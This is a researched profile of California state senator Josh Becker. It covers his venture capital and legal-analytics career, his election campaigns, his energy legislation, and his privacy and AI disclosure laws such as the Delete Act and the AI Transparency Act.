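# Josh Becker: from venture capital to AI legislation in the California State Senate

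## Who is Josh Becker, and what did he do before politics?

Josh Becker is a Democratic member of the California State Senate from Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley. His district includes Stanford University and Sand Hill Road, where many venture capital firms have their offices. He won his seat in November 2020, after two decades in venture capital, philanthropy and legal technology. He used to run a company that sold machine-learning software. As a senator, he wrote California's AI Transparency Act of 2024. In December 2026, he and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, proposed a bill to slow the development of AI. CBS News described the bill as a set of "speed limits" in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

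California has 40 state senators, who serve four-year terms. They vote on state laws and the budget, and do much of their work in committees, where they question witnesses and amend bills. A bill must pass both the Senate and the lower house, the State Assembly, before it reaches the governor, who can sign or veto it. The legislator who introduces a bill and carries it through is its author. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation or official that proposes the bill or formally backs it, though Ballotpedia, in *Josh Becker*, lists the bills he authored as "sponsored legislation". Bills that begin in the Senate are numbered with the prefix SB, and those that begin in the Assembly with AB. Numbering restarts with each two-year session, so SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, shares its number with unrelated bills from other sessions.

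### Education and first jobs

Becker majored in history at Williams College in Massachusetts, which he attended from 1987 to 1991, according to the candidate database Vote Smart. According to his official biography, the California Senate Democrats' *Senator Josh Becker*, he worked with refugees in Guatemala in the early 1990s and later started a basic school for repatriated refugees in El Salvador. In *Five questions for State Senator Josh Becker*, he told Hubbard (2023) that he came back from El Salvador wanting to get involved in service. Both accounts of the refugee work come from Becker or his colleagues.

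The order of his next few jobs is less clear. According to The Climate Center's *Senator Josh Becker*, he began his career at ICF International, an environmental consulting firm, where he advised companies such as General Electric on energy strategy. He also worked on Capitol Hill as press secretary to a Pennsylvania congresswoman, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *Supercharging Patent Lawyers With AI*, and then joined the internet startup EarthWeb. Stanford Law School's *Josh Becker*, a conference biography, describes him as EarthWeb's second employee. A later biography from the school lists him on "the Founding team of Dice.com", the technology jobs site. These are probably the same job, since IEEE Spectrum gives the employer as "EarthWeb/DICE".

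He then earned a joint degree in law and business from Stanford in 1999, but never practised law. He spent the summer of 1997 working at Netscape and the summer of 1998 at the consultancy McKinsey. As a student he co-founded the Stanford Board Fellows programme, which trains students to sit on the boards of local nonprofits. By the time he was running Lex Machina, the programme was placing almost 15 percent of Stanford's business students each year.

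### Venture capital and Full Circle

From 1999 to 2001 Becker was an associate at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, where he worked on internet and wireless investments. His conference biography places him on Redpoint's "founding team", which sounds grander than "associate", the title Vote Smart gives, but a junior employee can be part of a founding team. Venture capital firms raise money from wealthy families, endowments and other institutions, buy shares in young companies, and count on a few large successes to make up for the failures. From 2001 to 2005 Becker worked in corporate development at Agile Software, which Oracle later bought.

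In 2000, while at Redpoint, Becker started the Full Circle Fund, a group of Bay Area professionals who give money and time to nonprofits. *How Does the Full Circle Fund Work in the Bay Area?*, published by Inside Philanthropy, describes a typical project in which four to ten members work unpaid for three or four months on a problem the nonprofit needs to solve. Members sort themselves into "circles" by subject, and Becker led the one on energy and environment. Stanford Law School's biography also lists "public policy advocacy" among the fund's activities, and the California Senate Democrats' biography credits the fund with supporting "policy innovations" in economic opportunity, education, the environment and health. The idea was that business people who had worked with a nonprofit on a public problem would also argue for changes in policy. This advocacy is much less well documented than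 the grants and volunteer work, and neither biography names a law or rule that resulted from it.

Stanford Law School reports that Full Circle raised more than $2.5 million in six years, while Intellispect, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, counts 70 grants worth $998,054 since 2014. The Intellispect total is the most reliable figure for money given away, but it omits the group's first fourteen years and the value of volunteers' time. Grants stopped for a while during the Covid pandemic, and Full Circle Fund writes in *About our group* that they resumed in 2024. Vote Smart slightly overstates Becker's role by listing him as chair from 2000 to the present. The group's 2019 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, names two other people as chairman that year and lists Becker as an ordinary board member.

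### New Cycle Capital

Becker returned to investing in 2007 with New Cycle Capital, which he co-founded with Benjamin Black. The fund was for early-stage companies in what they called the green economy, and in services for people on low incomes. PE Week's *Do-gooder fund aims to raise $50M*, written at the launch, names both men as co-founders, and the California Senate Democrats also say Becker "cofounded" it. However, CalMatters' *Josh Becker* calls him "the founder of a venture capital firm", and the Climate Center calls him New Cycle's founder.

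Most venture capitalists judge a startup by how much money it might return. Some funds at the time had a "double bottom line", meaning they also had a social target, and they were often restricted in some way, such as to investing in a single region. Banks invested in a number of them to satisfy federal rules on socially useful lending and investment. Becker and Black wanted the social benefit without the restrictions. They chose industries in which they thought a company would do good just by selling its product, and looked for the same returns there as any other investor. Becker told PE Week that he expected to earn investors six to twelve times their money. Andy Rappaport, a venture capitalist who with his wife put a seven-figure sum into New Cycle, explained the reasoning to Glasner in *5 questions with Andy Rappaport*. He said that a business is more likely to earn a below-average return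 if it is allowed to.

They applied the idea loosely in their first four investments, which they made with their own money. Positive Energy, later renamed Opower, worked on energy efficiency, and TerraPass sold carbon offsets. Sneaker Villa was a chain of inner-city shops with $20 million in revenue. VentureBeat reported that the company hoped to create $100 million in stock-option wealth for employees in America's poorest communities. CitizenHawk fought domain-name fraud, which does not clearly fit either of the fund's two themes. Neither the $50 million target nor the hoped-for sixfold return is evidence that the approach made money. Rappaport conceded that few companies of this kind had yet been sold or gone public, which is how venture investors get their money back.

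Clean energy also drew Becker towards politics. In 2007 he helped start CleanTech for Obama, a campaign group of people in the industry. He later told Hubbard that this work showed him what he could do by combining his business experience with government.

### Lex Machina

Lex Machina, the company Becker ran for longest, began as a research project by Mark Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford Law School. In 2006 Lemley wanted to know where it was best to file a patent case but could not find even basic figures, according to LexisNexis's *Behind the Scenes with Lex Machina*. He responded by creating the Intellectual Property Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of patent and other intellectual property lawsuits since 2000. Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and other donors gave more than $3.5 million. Becker explained the donors' interest to Artificial Lawyer in *The Lex Machina Story* (2017), saying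 that technology companies wanted data to defend themselves against lawsuits from "patent trolls", firms that make no products and earn their money from patent claims.

Donations could not cover the cost of a growing database. In January 2010, Stanford Law School announced that a private company, Lex Machina, would sell a commercial version and keep a free one for academics, judges, policymakers and the media (Stanford Law School, 2010). Joshua Walker and George Gregory, who had built the database, founded the company, and Walker was its first chief executive.

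What the company sold was legal analytics, software that turns court records into statistics on judges, lawyers, parties and outcomes. The records were already public, but they sat on the websites of 94 federal district courts, each with its own variant of electronic filing. IEEE Spectrum, which gave the fullest outside account of the system, described the work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers wrote a separate crawler, a program that downloads documents automatically, for each court's site, and then put the results into a common format.
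2. Staff corrected the courts' own labels. Walker said that more than half of all cases had the wrong code for the final decision, and many patent, copyright and trademark cases carried the wrong tag. Sorting this out by hand took about 100,000 hours.
3. Software matched different names for the same party, such as IBM and International Business Machines. One law firm appeared under 89 spellings.
4. Language-processing programs classified each document. They had to separate a ruling that decides a case without a full trial, known as a summary judgment, from a minor filing that merely mentions one. A legal analyst checked the results, an engineer adjusted the rules, and they repeated the cycle.

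Becker told Artificial Lawyer that general-purpose language software could not reliably work out what "dismiss" meant in a particular document, or who had written a motion, so the company built its own, called Lexpressions.

A subscriber paying around $50,000 a year could look up how quickly a judge moved cases along, which lawyers had done best against a particular patent troll, and what it usually cost to fight one. The drug company Impax Laboratories used the database to plan when to bring generic medicines to market and to check on the lawyers it hired. Becker liked to compare the service to *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about a baseball team that picked players by statistics. The comparison is a little generous, because a lawyer can have a high win rate just by taking easy cases.

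Becker became chief executive of Lex Machina in 2011, when it had a few paying customers. The company rewrote all of its code over the next few years. By September 2013 it had 20 staff, about $2 million in revenue over the previous twelve months and a new investment round of $4.8 million, according to Hoge's *Lex Machina* (2013). The California Senate Democrats credit Becker with turning a Stanford public interest project into "a nationally recognized platform". The company did grow under Becker, but when he arrived it had been a private company for at least a year and already had a chief executive.

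The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, also used Lex Machina's data. Its study of the patent system drew on records of 500 patent lawsuits from 2007 to 2011. The number of defendants rose by 129 percent over that period. Companies and institutions that make no products brought only about a fifth of the suits, while lawsuits over software patents accounted for about 89 percent of the increase in defendants. Hoge inferred that the argument over who was suing might have missed the point, and that the type of patent mattered more. This result was awkward for Lex Machina, whose donors had worried about patent trolls, but it showed why the data was worth collecting. Becker told Hoge he was excited to provide "the data that is leading to this debate".

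### The sale and the accelerator

To move beyond intellectual property, Lex Machina needed far more court documents. Buying enough of them from PACER, the federal courts' online records system, would have cost tens of millions of dollars, while the legal publisher LexisNexis already held many millions of documents. In 2015 the managers negotiated with new investors and LexisNexis in parallel. They had both offers ready to sign on the day they decided to sell to LexisNexis. LexisNexis (2015) announced the purchase on 23 November without disclosing the price, and said that 45 of the top 100 intellectual property law firms used Lex Machina. Becker explained that "access to content" was the only thing keeping the company out of other areas of law.

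He stayed on under the new owner, but LexisNexis's accounts differ on how long he remained chief executive. According to its company history, Karl Harris succeeded him in 2017, but LexisNexis (2018) still called Becker chief executive in a press release from August 2018. Stanford Law School's later biography says he held the post for seven years, which fits 2018 better. Afterwards he was chairman of Lex Machina and head of legal analytics at LexisNexis.

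Becker also led the LexisNexis Legal Tech Accelerator, a programme to help young companies get started. It gave them access to LexisNexis data, weekly sessions with Becker and other executives, and desks for up to three people for three months in Lex Machina's offices. LexisNexis (2016) announced the programme on 8 December 2016, and LexisNexis (2017) reported that the first five companies had started in April 2017. By September 2020 it had reached its fifth group. Some biographies date the programme much too late. The Candidate dates it to 2020, and the California Senate Democrats' "most recently he founded a legal tech accelerator" could be read the same way. "Founded" also overstates his role, since this was a LexisNexis programme that Becker ran.

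During the same years, Becker helped start a biotechnology company. CalMatters writes that he "founded a biotech firm" after his father died of brain cancer, but the California Senate Democrats write, more accurately, that he "helped start" one. Vote Smart lists him as co-founder of Radimmune from 2016, and The Org's *Ekaterina Dadachova* lists Dadachova, a specialist in radioactive medicines, as a co-founder and the scientific founder. Goodwin Biotechnology (2018) reported, when it took on part of the manufacturing work, that the company was developing antibody treatments for melanoma and other cancers.

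Becker left legal technology on 30 September 2020, five weeks before the election. That day he gave an interview to the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi (2020), who introduced it as a look back over Becker's career, with his observations on the industry and advice for startups. Becker had described his goals for public office that February in *Candidate in Silicon Valley state senate race attracts big-name supporters* (Rod, 2020): "I'm motivated by innovative solutions to big public problems." He listed education, environmental policy, housing and transportation, but not AI, which he had been selling to lawyers for nine years. He also wanted to become the state's leader on climate change.

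## How did he reach the State Senate, and what is his role there?

### Appointments and early campaigns

Becker held three appointed posts before he won an election. Governor Jerry Brown appointed him to the California State Workforce Development Board, which advises the governor on job training. He served there for seven years, according to the California Senate Democrats. He also sat on San Mateo County's Child Care Partnership Council. That was probably a local appointment, because Becker credited Brown only with the state post in his answers to a 2020 Ballotpedia candidate survey. Finally, he was a founding trustee at the University of California's new campus in Merced and, by his own count, served for 15 years. The Almanac's *Newcomer takes funding lead in Assembly race* (2010) placed him on the "University of California Board of Trustees", but a Board of Regents governs the university,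 so the newspaper probably meant the Merced post.

In 2010 Becker ran for the State Assembly in the 21st district, where the sitting member, Ira Ruskin, had reached his term limit. His opponents in the Democratic primary were Rich Gordon, who was in his twelfth year as a San Mateo County supervisor, and Yoriko Kishimoto, who had spent eight years on Palo Alto's city council. Becker, who had never held elected office, called himself an "innovation Democrat" and campaigned mainly on clean-technology jobs. He raised $219,643 in a little over three months, against Gordon's $195,360. His about 300 donors included people at Google, Hewlett Packard, Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and executives of companies that New Cycle Capital had invested in.

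Becker lost the Democratic Assembly primary to Gordon, who had 37.9 percent by the next morning to Becker's 33.8 and Kishimoto's 28.3, according to The Almanac's *Rich Gordon wins Democratic Assembly primary* (2010). Becker blamed name recognition, telling Palo Alto Online, "It's a big district and you can't meet everyone." He ran again in February 2016, when Gordon reached his own term limit, but withdrew the next month because his father was seriously ill, according to Palo Alto Online's *Josh Becker withdraws from Assembly race* (2016).

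### The 2020 election

On the day Becker lost in 2010, Californians voted to replace party primaries for state offices with a "top-two" primary. All the candidates now run on one ballot, and any voter can choose any of them. The two with the most votes advance to the November election, even if they belong to the same party. A party with too many candidates can therefore split its vote and lose a place it would otherwise have won.

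This is nearly what happened in the 13th Senate district in March 2020. Jerry Hill, the Democratic senator, was leaving after 12 years in the Legislature, the most state law allows. Five Democrats, one Republican and one Libertarian ran to replace him. The table shows their results and the main outside spending that The Almanac's *Outside spending in state Senate race ramps up in final days* (2020) reported up to 20 February.

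| Candidate | Party | Vote share | Main outside spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Becker | Democratic | 23.8% | $381,176 for |
| Alex Glew | Republican | 17.3% | – |
| Sally Lieber | Democratic | 17.1% | about $161,600 against |
| Shelly Masur | Democratic | 16.2% | $224,706 for |
| Annie Oliva | Democratic | 11.9% | $576,120 for |
| Mike Brownrigg | Democratic | 11.6% | $457,400 for |
| John Webster | Libertarian | 2.1% | – |

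The five Democrats won almost 81 percent of the vote between them, but Glew, a Republican engineer from Los Altos, took second place, 605 votes ahead of Lieber, a Democrat and former member of the Assembly. This made November much easier for Becker, because about 53 percent of the district's voters were registered Democrats that February and only 15 percent were Republicans. If Lieber had finished second, Becker would have faced a fellow Democrat, as Hill did in 2012. Hill beat Lieber that year with 66 percent of the vote, and four years later he won 76 percent against a Republican.

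Becker's own campaign had raised $996,229 by 20 February, about twice as much as Masur's. Outside groups called independent expenditure committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate (KQED, *Brace for the Deluge*, 2020). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $500,000 to one that supported Becker, which spent the money on mailers, polling and consultants. Estate agents paid for most of the outside campaign for Oliva, teachers' and doctors' groups backed Masur, and Brownrigg's mother contributed $460,000 to help her son. The state Chamber of Commerce sponsored one of the two committees attacking Lieber, and that committee took money from a group sponsored by the ride-hailing company Lyft.

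KQED's *Surprise Results, and Millions Spent, in State Legislative Primaries* (2020) reports that the leading Democrats and the committees spent more than $5 million, making this the most expensive legislative race in California. More money did not reliably bring more votes. Oliva had the most outside help and came fifth, while Glew spent the least and came second. Becker told the San Mateo Daily Journal by email that the candidates had finished in inverse order to the money they raised, although he was the obvious exception. The attacks on Lieber may have mattered more, given how few votes separated her from Glew.

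Becker also had the strongest endorsements, from Hill, Governor Gavin Newsom and Kamala Harris, then a US senator. He said he had known Harris for 15 years and that she had supported Full Circle's work. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, backed him too. In November he beat Glew by 348,005 votes to 113,315, or 75.4 percent to 24.6. This was almost exactly Hill's margin in 2016, so it probably had more to do with the district than with Becker. He took office on 7 December 2020.

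### Congress and re-election

In November 2023 Anna Eshoo, who represented much of the same area in Congress, announced that she would retire. Becker considered running for her seat, but on 6 December he said he would stay in the State Senate because he loved the job and had "big plans" for climate change, early learning and economic opportunity, according to Palo Alto Online's *Evan Low, Julie Lythcott-Haims join race for Eshoo's seat in Congress* (2023). Six Democrats had already filed papers to run, and many observers considered Joe Simitian, a county supervisor, the front runner, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Becker won't run for House, decides to stay in state Senate*.

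Becker won re-election more easily. He took 73.6 percent of the vote in the March 2024 primary (California Secretary of State, 2024) and beat Glew again in November with 72.5 percent. His term ends on 4 December 2028, and the 12-year limit would allow him one more term.

### The district and its industry

A California state senator represents about a million people. Becker's district covers most of San Mateo County and northern Santa Clara County. An independent commission redrew its boundaries in 2021. The district includes the headquarters of Google, in Mountain View, and Meta, in Menlo Park, where Becker lives. OpenAI and Anthropic are just outside it, in San Francisco. Becker's technology bills therefore often regulate companies that employ his constituents.

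The case for having a former investor and software executive in this seat is that he knows the business. Becker has raised money, sold a company and run a product that depended on collecting and labelling huge numbers of records. That experience, which few legislators have, should make him harder to fool when a lobbyist claims that a rule is technically impossible or would ruin startups.

One argument against Becker is that he might see the industry's problems as the industry does, and that its money helped elect him. Technology workers and venture capitalists paid for much of his 2010 campaign, and Hoffman's $500,000 was a large sum for a legislative primary. According to CalMatters, which tracks gifts and travel accepted by legislators, Becker took about $2,600 in travel, meals and drinks from 2022 to 2024 from Microsoft, the trade group TechNet and a foundation for the state's "technology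 and innovation economy". That is a small sum compared with the $13,161 cost of a single 2021 trip with the California Foundation on the Environment and the Economy. If the industry influences him, it is more likely to be through campaign money and old friendships than through meals and drinks.

His views on tax don't fully fit either account. In an interview summarised by the League of Women Voters (2026), he opposed a proposed tax on billionaires. He called it poorly written and objected to taxing unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of shares that the owner has not sold. Many founders and investors in his district would agree. But he also suggested raising money by taxing digital goods, charging large companies whose workers rely on public health insurance, and changing the property tax limits that favour long-standing owners.

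### Committee posts

Committees decide which bills reach the full Senate, and a chair has considerable control over hearings and amendments. Becker's committee posts have changed several times, and some published lists are out of date. The California Senate Democrats' biography, for instance, gives the posts from his first session.

| Period | Chair or vice chair | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
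| 2021–22 | Chair, Subcommittee on the Clean Energy Future; vice chair, Joint Committee on Climate Change Policies | Energy, Utilities and Communications; Business, Professions and Economic Development; Governmental Organization; Transportation; Joint Audit |
| 2023–24 | – | Energy, Utilities and Communications; Budget and Fiscal Review; Business, Professions and Economic Development; Transportation; Joint Budget |
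| 2025 | Chair, Energy, Utilities and Communications | Human Services; Insurance; Joint Audit |
| 2026 | Chair, Natural Resources and Water; chair, Human Services | Energy, Utilities and Communications; Insurance; Transportation; Joint Audit |

The Energy committee, the one constant in the table, handles bills on electricity, gas and telecommunications. These include bills on the powers of the Public Utilities Commission, which sets what private utilities can charge. Becker became the committee's chair in January 2025, as Yoshikoshi reported, and held the post for about a year. Monique Limón, the Senate's new leader, reshuffled the committees that December and made Benjamin Allen the Energy chair from 1 February 2026, according to California State Senate's *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments* (2025). Becker instead got Natural Resources and Water,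 which covers matters such as forests, wildfire and the coast, and Human Services, which covers child care and public assistance. The Climate Center also lists him as chair of a select committee on economic development and innovation. Select committees study a subject but do not normally vote on bills.

Becker did not sit on the committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection in 2026. He could introduce bills on those subjects, but other senators would amend them and vote on them first.

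### Energy and climate

Most of Becker's legislative work has been on energy and climate. In 2022 his bills included an earlier net-zero target for state agencies and more frequent reports from electricity suppliers on where their power came from. In February 2026 he told the League of Women Voters that nine of his 15 bills that year would deal with wildfire and energy. He has also worked on criminal justice, including free phone calls for prisoners, and on child care.

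His largest energy law is SB 254, which Newsom signed on 19 September 2025. It was a response to electricity prices that had gone up by 90 percent in ten years for customers of Southern California Edison, one of the state's three big private utilities, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The law is long, but three parts matter most for bills:

1. **Wildfire equipment.** Utilities normally earn a profit for shareholders on the money they invest in equipment. SB 254 stops them from earning it on $6 billion of wildfire safety spending, which they can pay for with cheaper bonds instead. TURN's *SB 254 (Becker)*, from a consumer group, puts the savings at $3 billion over the first ten years.
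2. **Power lines.** A state bank can lend money at low rates to companies building new transmission lines. They repay it into a fund that lends it out again. TURN expects this to save up to half of the cost that customers would otherwise bear.
3. **The Wildfire Fund.** This fund pays victims of fires that utility equipment starts, and claims from the January 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles County threatened to empty it. SB 254 adds up to $18 billion, half from shareholders and half from customers.

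The third part makes it hard to say how much customers will save overall. Customers' $9 billion comes from a ten-year extension of a charge that would have ended in 2035, which doesn't raise monthly bills but keeps them higher for longer. TURN counts this as a cost that future laws should offset. Newsom's administration argued that letting the fund run out would be worse, because nervous investors would charge utilities more to borrow. It estimated that each 1 percent rise in financing costs would add about $5 to a monthly bill, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 254 (Becker and Petrie-Norris)* (2025). The argument is reasonable, but an avoided cost is much harder to measure than a lower bill.

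The roughly $3 billion that the Assembly's analysis lists under "estimated cost savings" for power lines is the amount of cheaper financing the state might attract. Customers would save only the difference in interest and profit. Newsom's promise of "up to $60 billion" in refunds (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) referred to the whole package of energy bills he signed that day. TURN's $3 billion over ten years is the clearest estimate for SB 254 itself, and it covers only the wildfire equipment.

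Becker shares the credit for SB 254 with Assembly member Cottie Petrie-Norris, who wrote the bill with him, and with the Newsom administration, which proposed the extra money for the Wildfire Fund. Legislative leaders and the governor's office settled the package in the last days of the session, according to Canary Media's *California just passed a suite of bills to tackle rising energy costs*. Becker compared the bills to aircraft that might all land safely or all crash. SB 254 passed the Assembly 69 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 2, according to California Environmental Voters' *SB 254*. The law also ordered a study of better ways to share the cost of wildfires. When the study came out in 2026, Limón asked Becker and Senator Steve Padilla to coordinate the Senate's response, according to the California State Senate.

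Energy policy has also brought Becker back into contact with the technology industry, whose data centres need a great deal of electricity. He told the League of Women Voters that data centres were "neither good nor bad". By his figures, California uses only about 45 percent of its grid's capacity on average, and the grid runs short of capacity for about 40 hours a year, during heat waves. A data centre that cut its use in those hours could lower everyone's bills, because it would help pay for power lines that other customers already have to fund. He wants contracts to require these cuts and data centres to pay upfront for any upgrades they need.

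## How did privacy and AI become part of his legislation?

Becker's first major technology law, the Delete Act of 2023, dealt with personal data. In 2024 he wrote three more technology laws, two of them about AI, and Governor Newsom signed all three within ten days that September. The AI laws govern how companies use AI and what it produces, whereas his December 2026 bill would limit how companies develop it.

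### The Delete Act

Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Their files can include where people go, who their friends and relatives are, and conclusions drawn from their hobbies, income or beliefs, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. To opt out, people used to have to contact each broker separately, and few people know which brokers hold their data.

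Becker's bill, SB 362, became law in October 2023 and required the California Privacy Protection Agency, now also known as CalPrivacy, to build a single website where Californians could ask data brokers to delete their personal information. The agency opened the site, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), on 1 January 2026. A Californian can fill in the free form in under ten minutes, and the request goes to more than 600 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

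Brokers have had to act on the requests since 1 August 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* sets out the procedure. At least once every 45 days, a broker downloads the latest list of requests. It standardizes the format of its own records and "hashes" them, using a formula to turn each one into a code. When a code matches one on the list, the broker deletes the data, and it has 45 days to report what it did. A request can therefore take up to 90 days. If the broker can't resolve a request, it must at least stop selling that person's data. It must also keep a list of people who have asked for deletion, so that it doesn't collect or sell their information again.

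The matching is the weak point, because an old address or a different spelling produces a different code. Lex Machina had a similar problem with the names of law firms. CalPrivacy suggests that people add optional details, such as their phone's advertising ID, to improve the match. The law also lets companies keep data they collected directly from their customers, as Digital Watch's *California launches DROP tool to erase data broker records* points out. Brokers can keep information from public government records.

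By July 2026, more than 325,000 people had signed up, less than 1 percent of the state's population. It is too early to know how much data the brokers have deleted. But the law has already dealt with the main practical obstacle, since people can now submit one form instead of several hundred.

### Health insurance and brain data

SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers software that health insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. A licensed physician must review any decision to deny, delay or change care on those grounds, as Yoshikoshi reported. Insurers can still use AI, but they can't rely on it alone. Becker argued that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs". The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care coverage* (2024), and the California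 Medical Association supported it. Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect the following January. How much it protects patients depends on how carefully physicians review the software's recommendations.

SB 1223, which Newsom signed the same day, protects "neural data", which is information from measuring activity in a person's brain or nerves, such as a reading from a brain-sensing headset. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) explains that the law adds this data to the "sensitive personal information" that already gets extra protection under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The definition excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data, such as a guess about someone's mood from their typing. The Neurorights Foundation co-sponsored the bill, and California became the second state, after Colorado, with such a law, according to Perseus Strategies' *California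 Governor Gavin Newsom Signs the Nation's Strongest Neurorights Bill into Law* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) lists Becker as the bill's only author.

### The AI Transparency Act

Becker wrote SB 942 to help people find out whether AI had made a picture, video or recording. Early in 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. At one California school, 16 eighth-graders were victims of digitally manipulated images. Becker said that consumers had "the right to know" when AI had generated something.

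The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which Newsom signed, applied to companies and people who produce generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video. It covered only systems that were open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law exempted services that only provide games, films, television or "interactive experiences" that users do not make.

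The law required companies to offer users a visible label, or "manifest disclosure", which users could decline. It also required images, video and audio to carry an embedded, or "latent", disclosure that software can read but people can't see or hear. The latent disclosure gives the company's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either in the file itself or through a link to a web page.

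Each company also had to provide a free detection tool. Anyone can upload a file or enter its web address, and the tool reports the technical data it finds, without personal information about whoever made the file. Other programs must be able to use the tool, so a newspaper could build it into its own software.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so one that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, but the total could be much larger if a court counted every unmarked file separately.

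Suppose someone asks a popular image generator for a photograph of election workers shredding ballots. The company's software creates the picture, embeds the data in it, and offers a visible label, which anyone who wants to deceive voters will decline. The user posts the picture on social media. A voter who doubts it saves a copy, uploads it to the company's detection tool, and learns which system made it and when.

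The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) that screenshots, file compression and editing programs such as Photoshop can strip out embedded marks. The voter also has to guess which company made the picture, because each tool only needs to recognise its own company's output. If no tool finds a mark, the picture may be genuine, or it may have lost its mark or come from a system that the law doesn't cover. The committee also described how someone can make real evidence look false by feeding a real photograph into an AI system that adds a mark and changes nothing else.

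Companies can repair some of these breaks. The committee suggested that they keep a record of everything their systems produce, perhaps as hashes, and compare uploaded files with it. But a standard cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it would catch only exact copies. Repeating a short link many times across a picture protects better against cropping.

Systems that other people can download and alter are harder to control. Under the 2024 law, a company that licensed its system had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the embedded marks, but revocation doesn't remove the software from anyone's computer.

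### How the bill changed

The table compares Becker's bill in March 2024 with the law that Newsom signed six months later and the law as it stands after SB 1000, which Becker wrote in 2026.

| | Bill, March 2024 | Law, September 2024 | Law since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system | Over a million monthly users | Over a million monthly users | Any size |
| AI-written text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
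| Visible label | Compulsory | Company must offer it | No requirement |
| Embedded disclosure | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory where technically feasible |
| Free checking tool | Company's own | Company's own | Company's own or a third party's |
| State registration | Compulsory, with a fee | None | None |
| Who can sue companies | Attorney general | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsels | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsels |

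The first version of the bill largely followed a federal proposal, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups opposed it. In a letter of 9 April, they argued that the federal government should set the standards and that no program could watermark text (TechNet, 2024). They added that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and put fake marks into images. They also argued that the state registry was redundant because companies already had to make their tools public.

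Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that detection tools were too unreliable for the state to endorse. It said one had judged parts of the US Constitution likely to be AI-generated. This argument was stronger against general detectors than against Becker's bill, which only required companies to recognise their own systems' output. Becker conceded that watermarks would not stop all abuse but said they would provide "a measure of protection against harm".

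The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. By the time the Assembly's privacy committee heard it in June, Becker had made the visible label optional and dropped the registry. The committee's amendments removed most references to text. On 24 August, TechNet and its allies moved from opposition to neutral. Hoffman, Daylami and colleagues (2024) wrote to Becker that the amendments and the delayed start, which the final law set at 1 January 2026, had eased their concerns. Newsom signed the bill on 19 September.

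Some of these changes were useful corrections. The industry was right about text, which anyone can retype or copy without its metadata. Letting city attorneys and county counsels sue also made the law stronger.

Other changes weakened the bill. The visible label became optional, which left the decision to the people with the most reason to avoid it. The final law also dropped the June version's requirement that the embedded data identify which parts of a file AI had created or altered. That requirement would have helped with a real photograph in which someone had replaced only a face. The registry was less redundant than TechNet claimed, because a person with a suspicious picture doesn't know whose tool to try, and a single list would have helped. Still, Becker kept the embedded disclosure, which the Assembly committee considered much more important than the visible label, and TechNet and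 its allies expected the law to require "significant investment".

### The law in force

The Assembly committee had described a three-step plan: label AI content as fake, label recordings from cameras and microphones as real, and make online platforms show the labels. SB 942 covered only the first step. AB 853, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, added the other two. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect the embedded data, and from 2028 new cameras and other recording devices must be able to embed it. The voter in the example would then not have to guess which company's tool to use, as long as the data had not been removed.

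AB 853 also moved the start of Becker's law from 1 January to 2 August 2026 to match the European Union's AI Act, LexBlog reported. The requirements for embedded disclosures, optional visible labels and detection tools all began that day, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). In Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, Becker compared the embedded data to a "nutrition list" for digital content. The academics who led the European group on marking AI content said the Californian law had played "an instrumental role" in their work. Their praise appears in a press release from Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), but the shared start date supports the claim that the two governments were coordinating.

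The requirement to offer a visible label lasted less than two months. SB 1000, which passed the Senate 33 to 1, removed it and took effect as soon as it became law on 30 September 2026. Becker argued that visible labels imply that anything without a label is authentic. TechNet welcomed the change and called compulsory visible labelling "unfeasible", nearly reversing its 2024 position that disclosure to consumers should come first while watermarking technology developed. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had supported the original law, objected that visible labels were still the easiest way for people to tell where content came from. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) records all three positions.

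Becker's argument is sound on deception, since few people trying to deceive would have chosen the label. But ordinary viewers have lost the only sign they could see without a tool. Until the platforms' duties begin in January 2027, the law will mostly help people who are suspicious enough to check.

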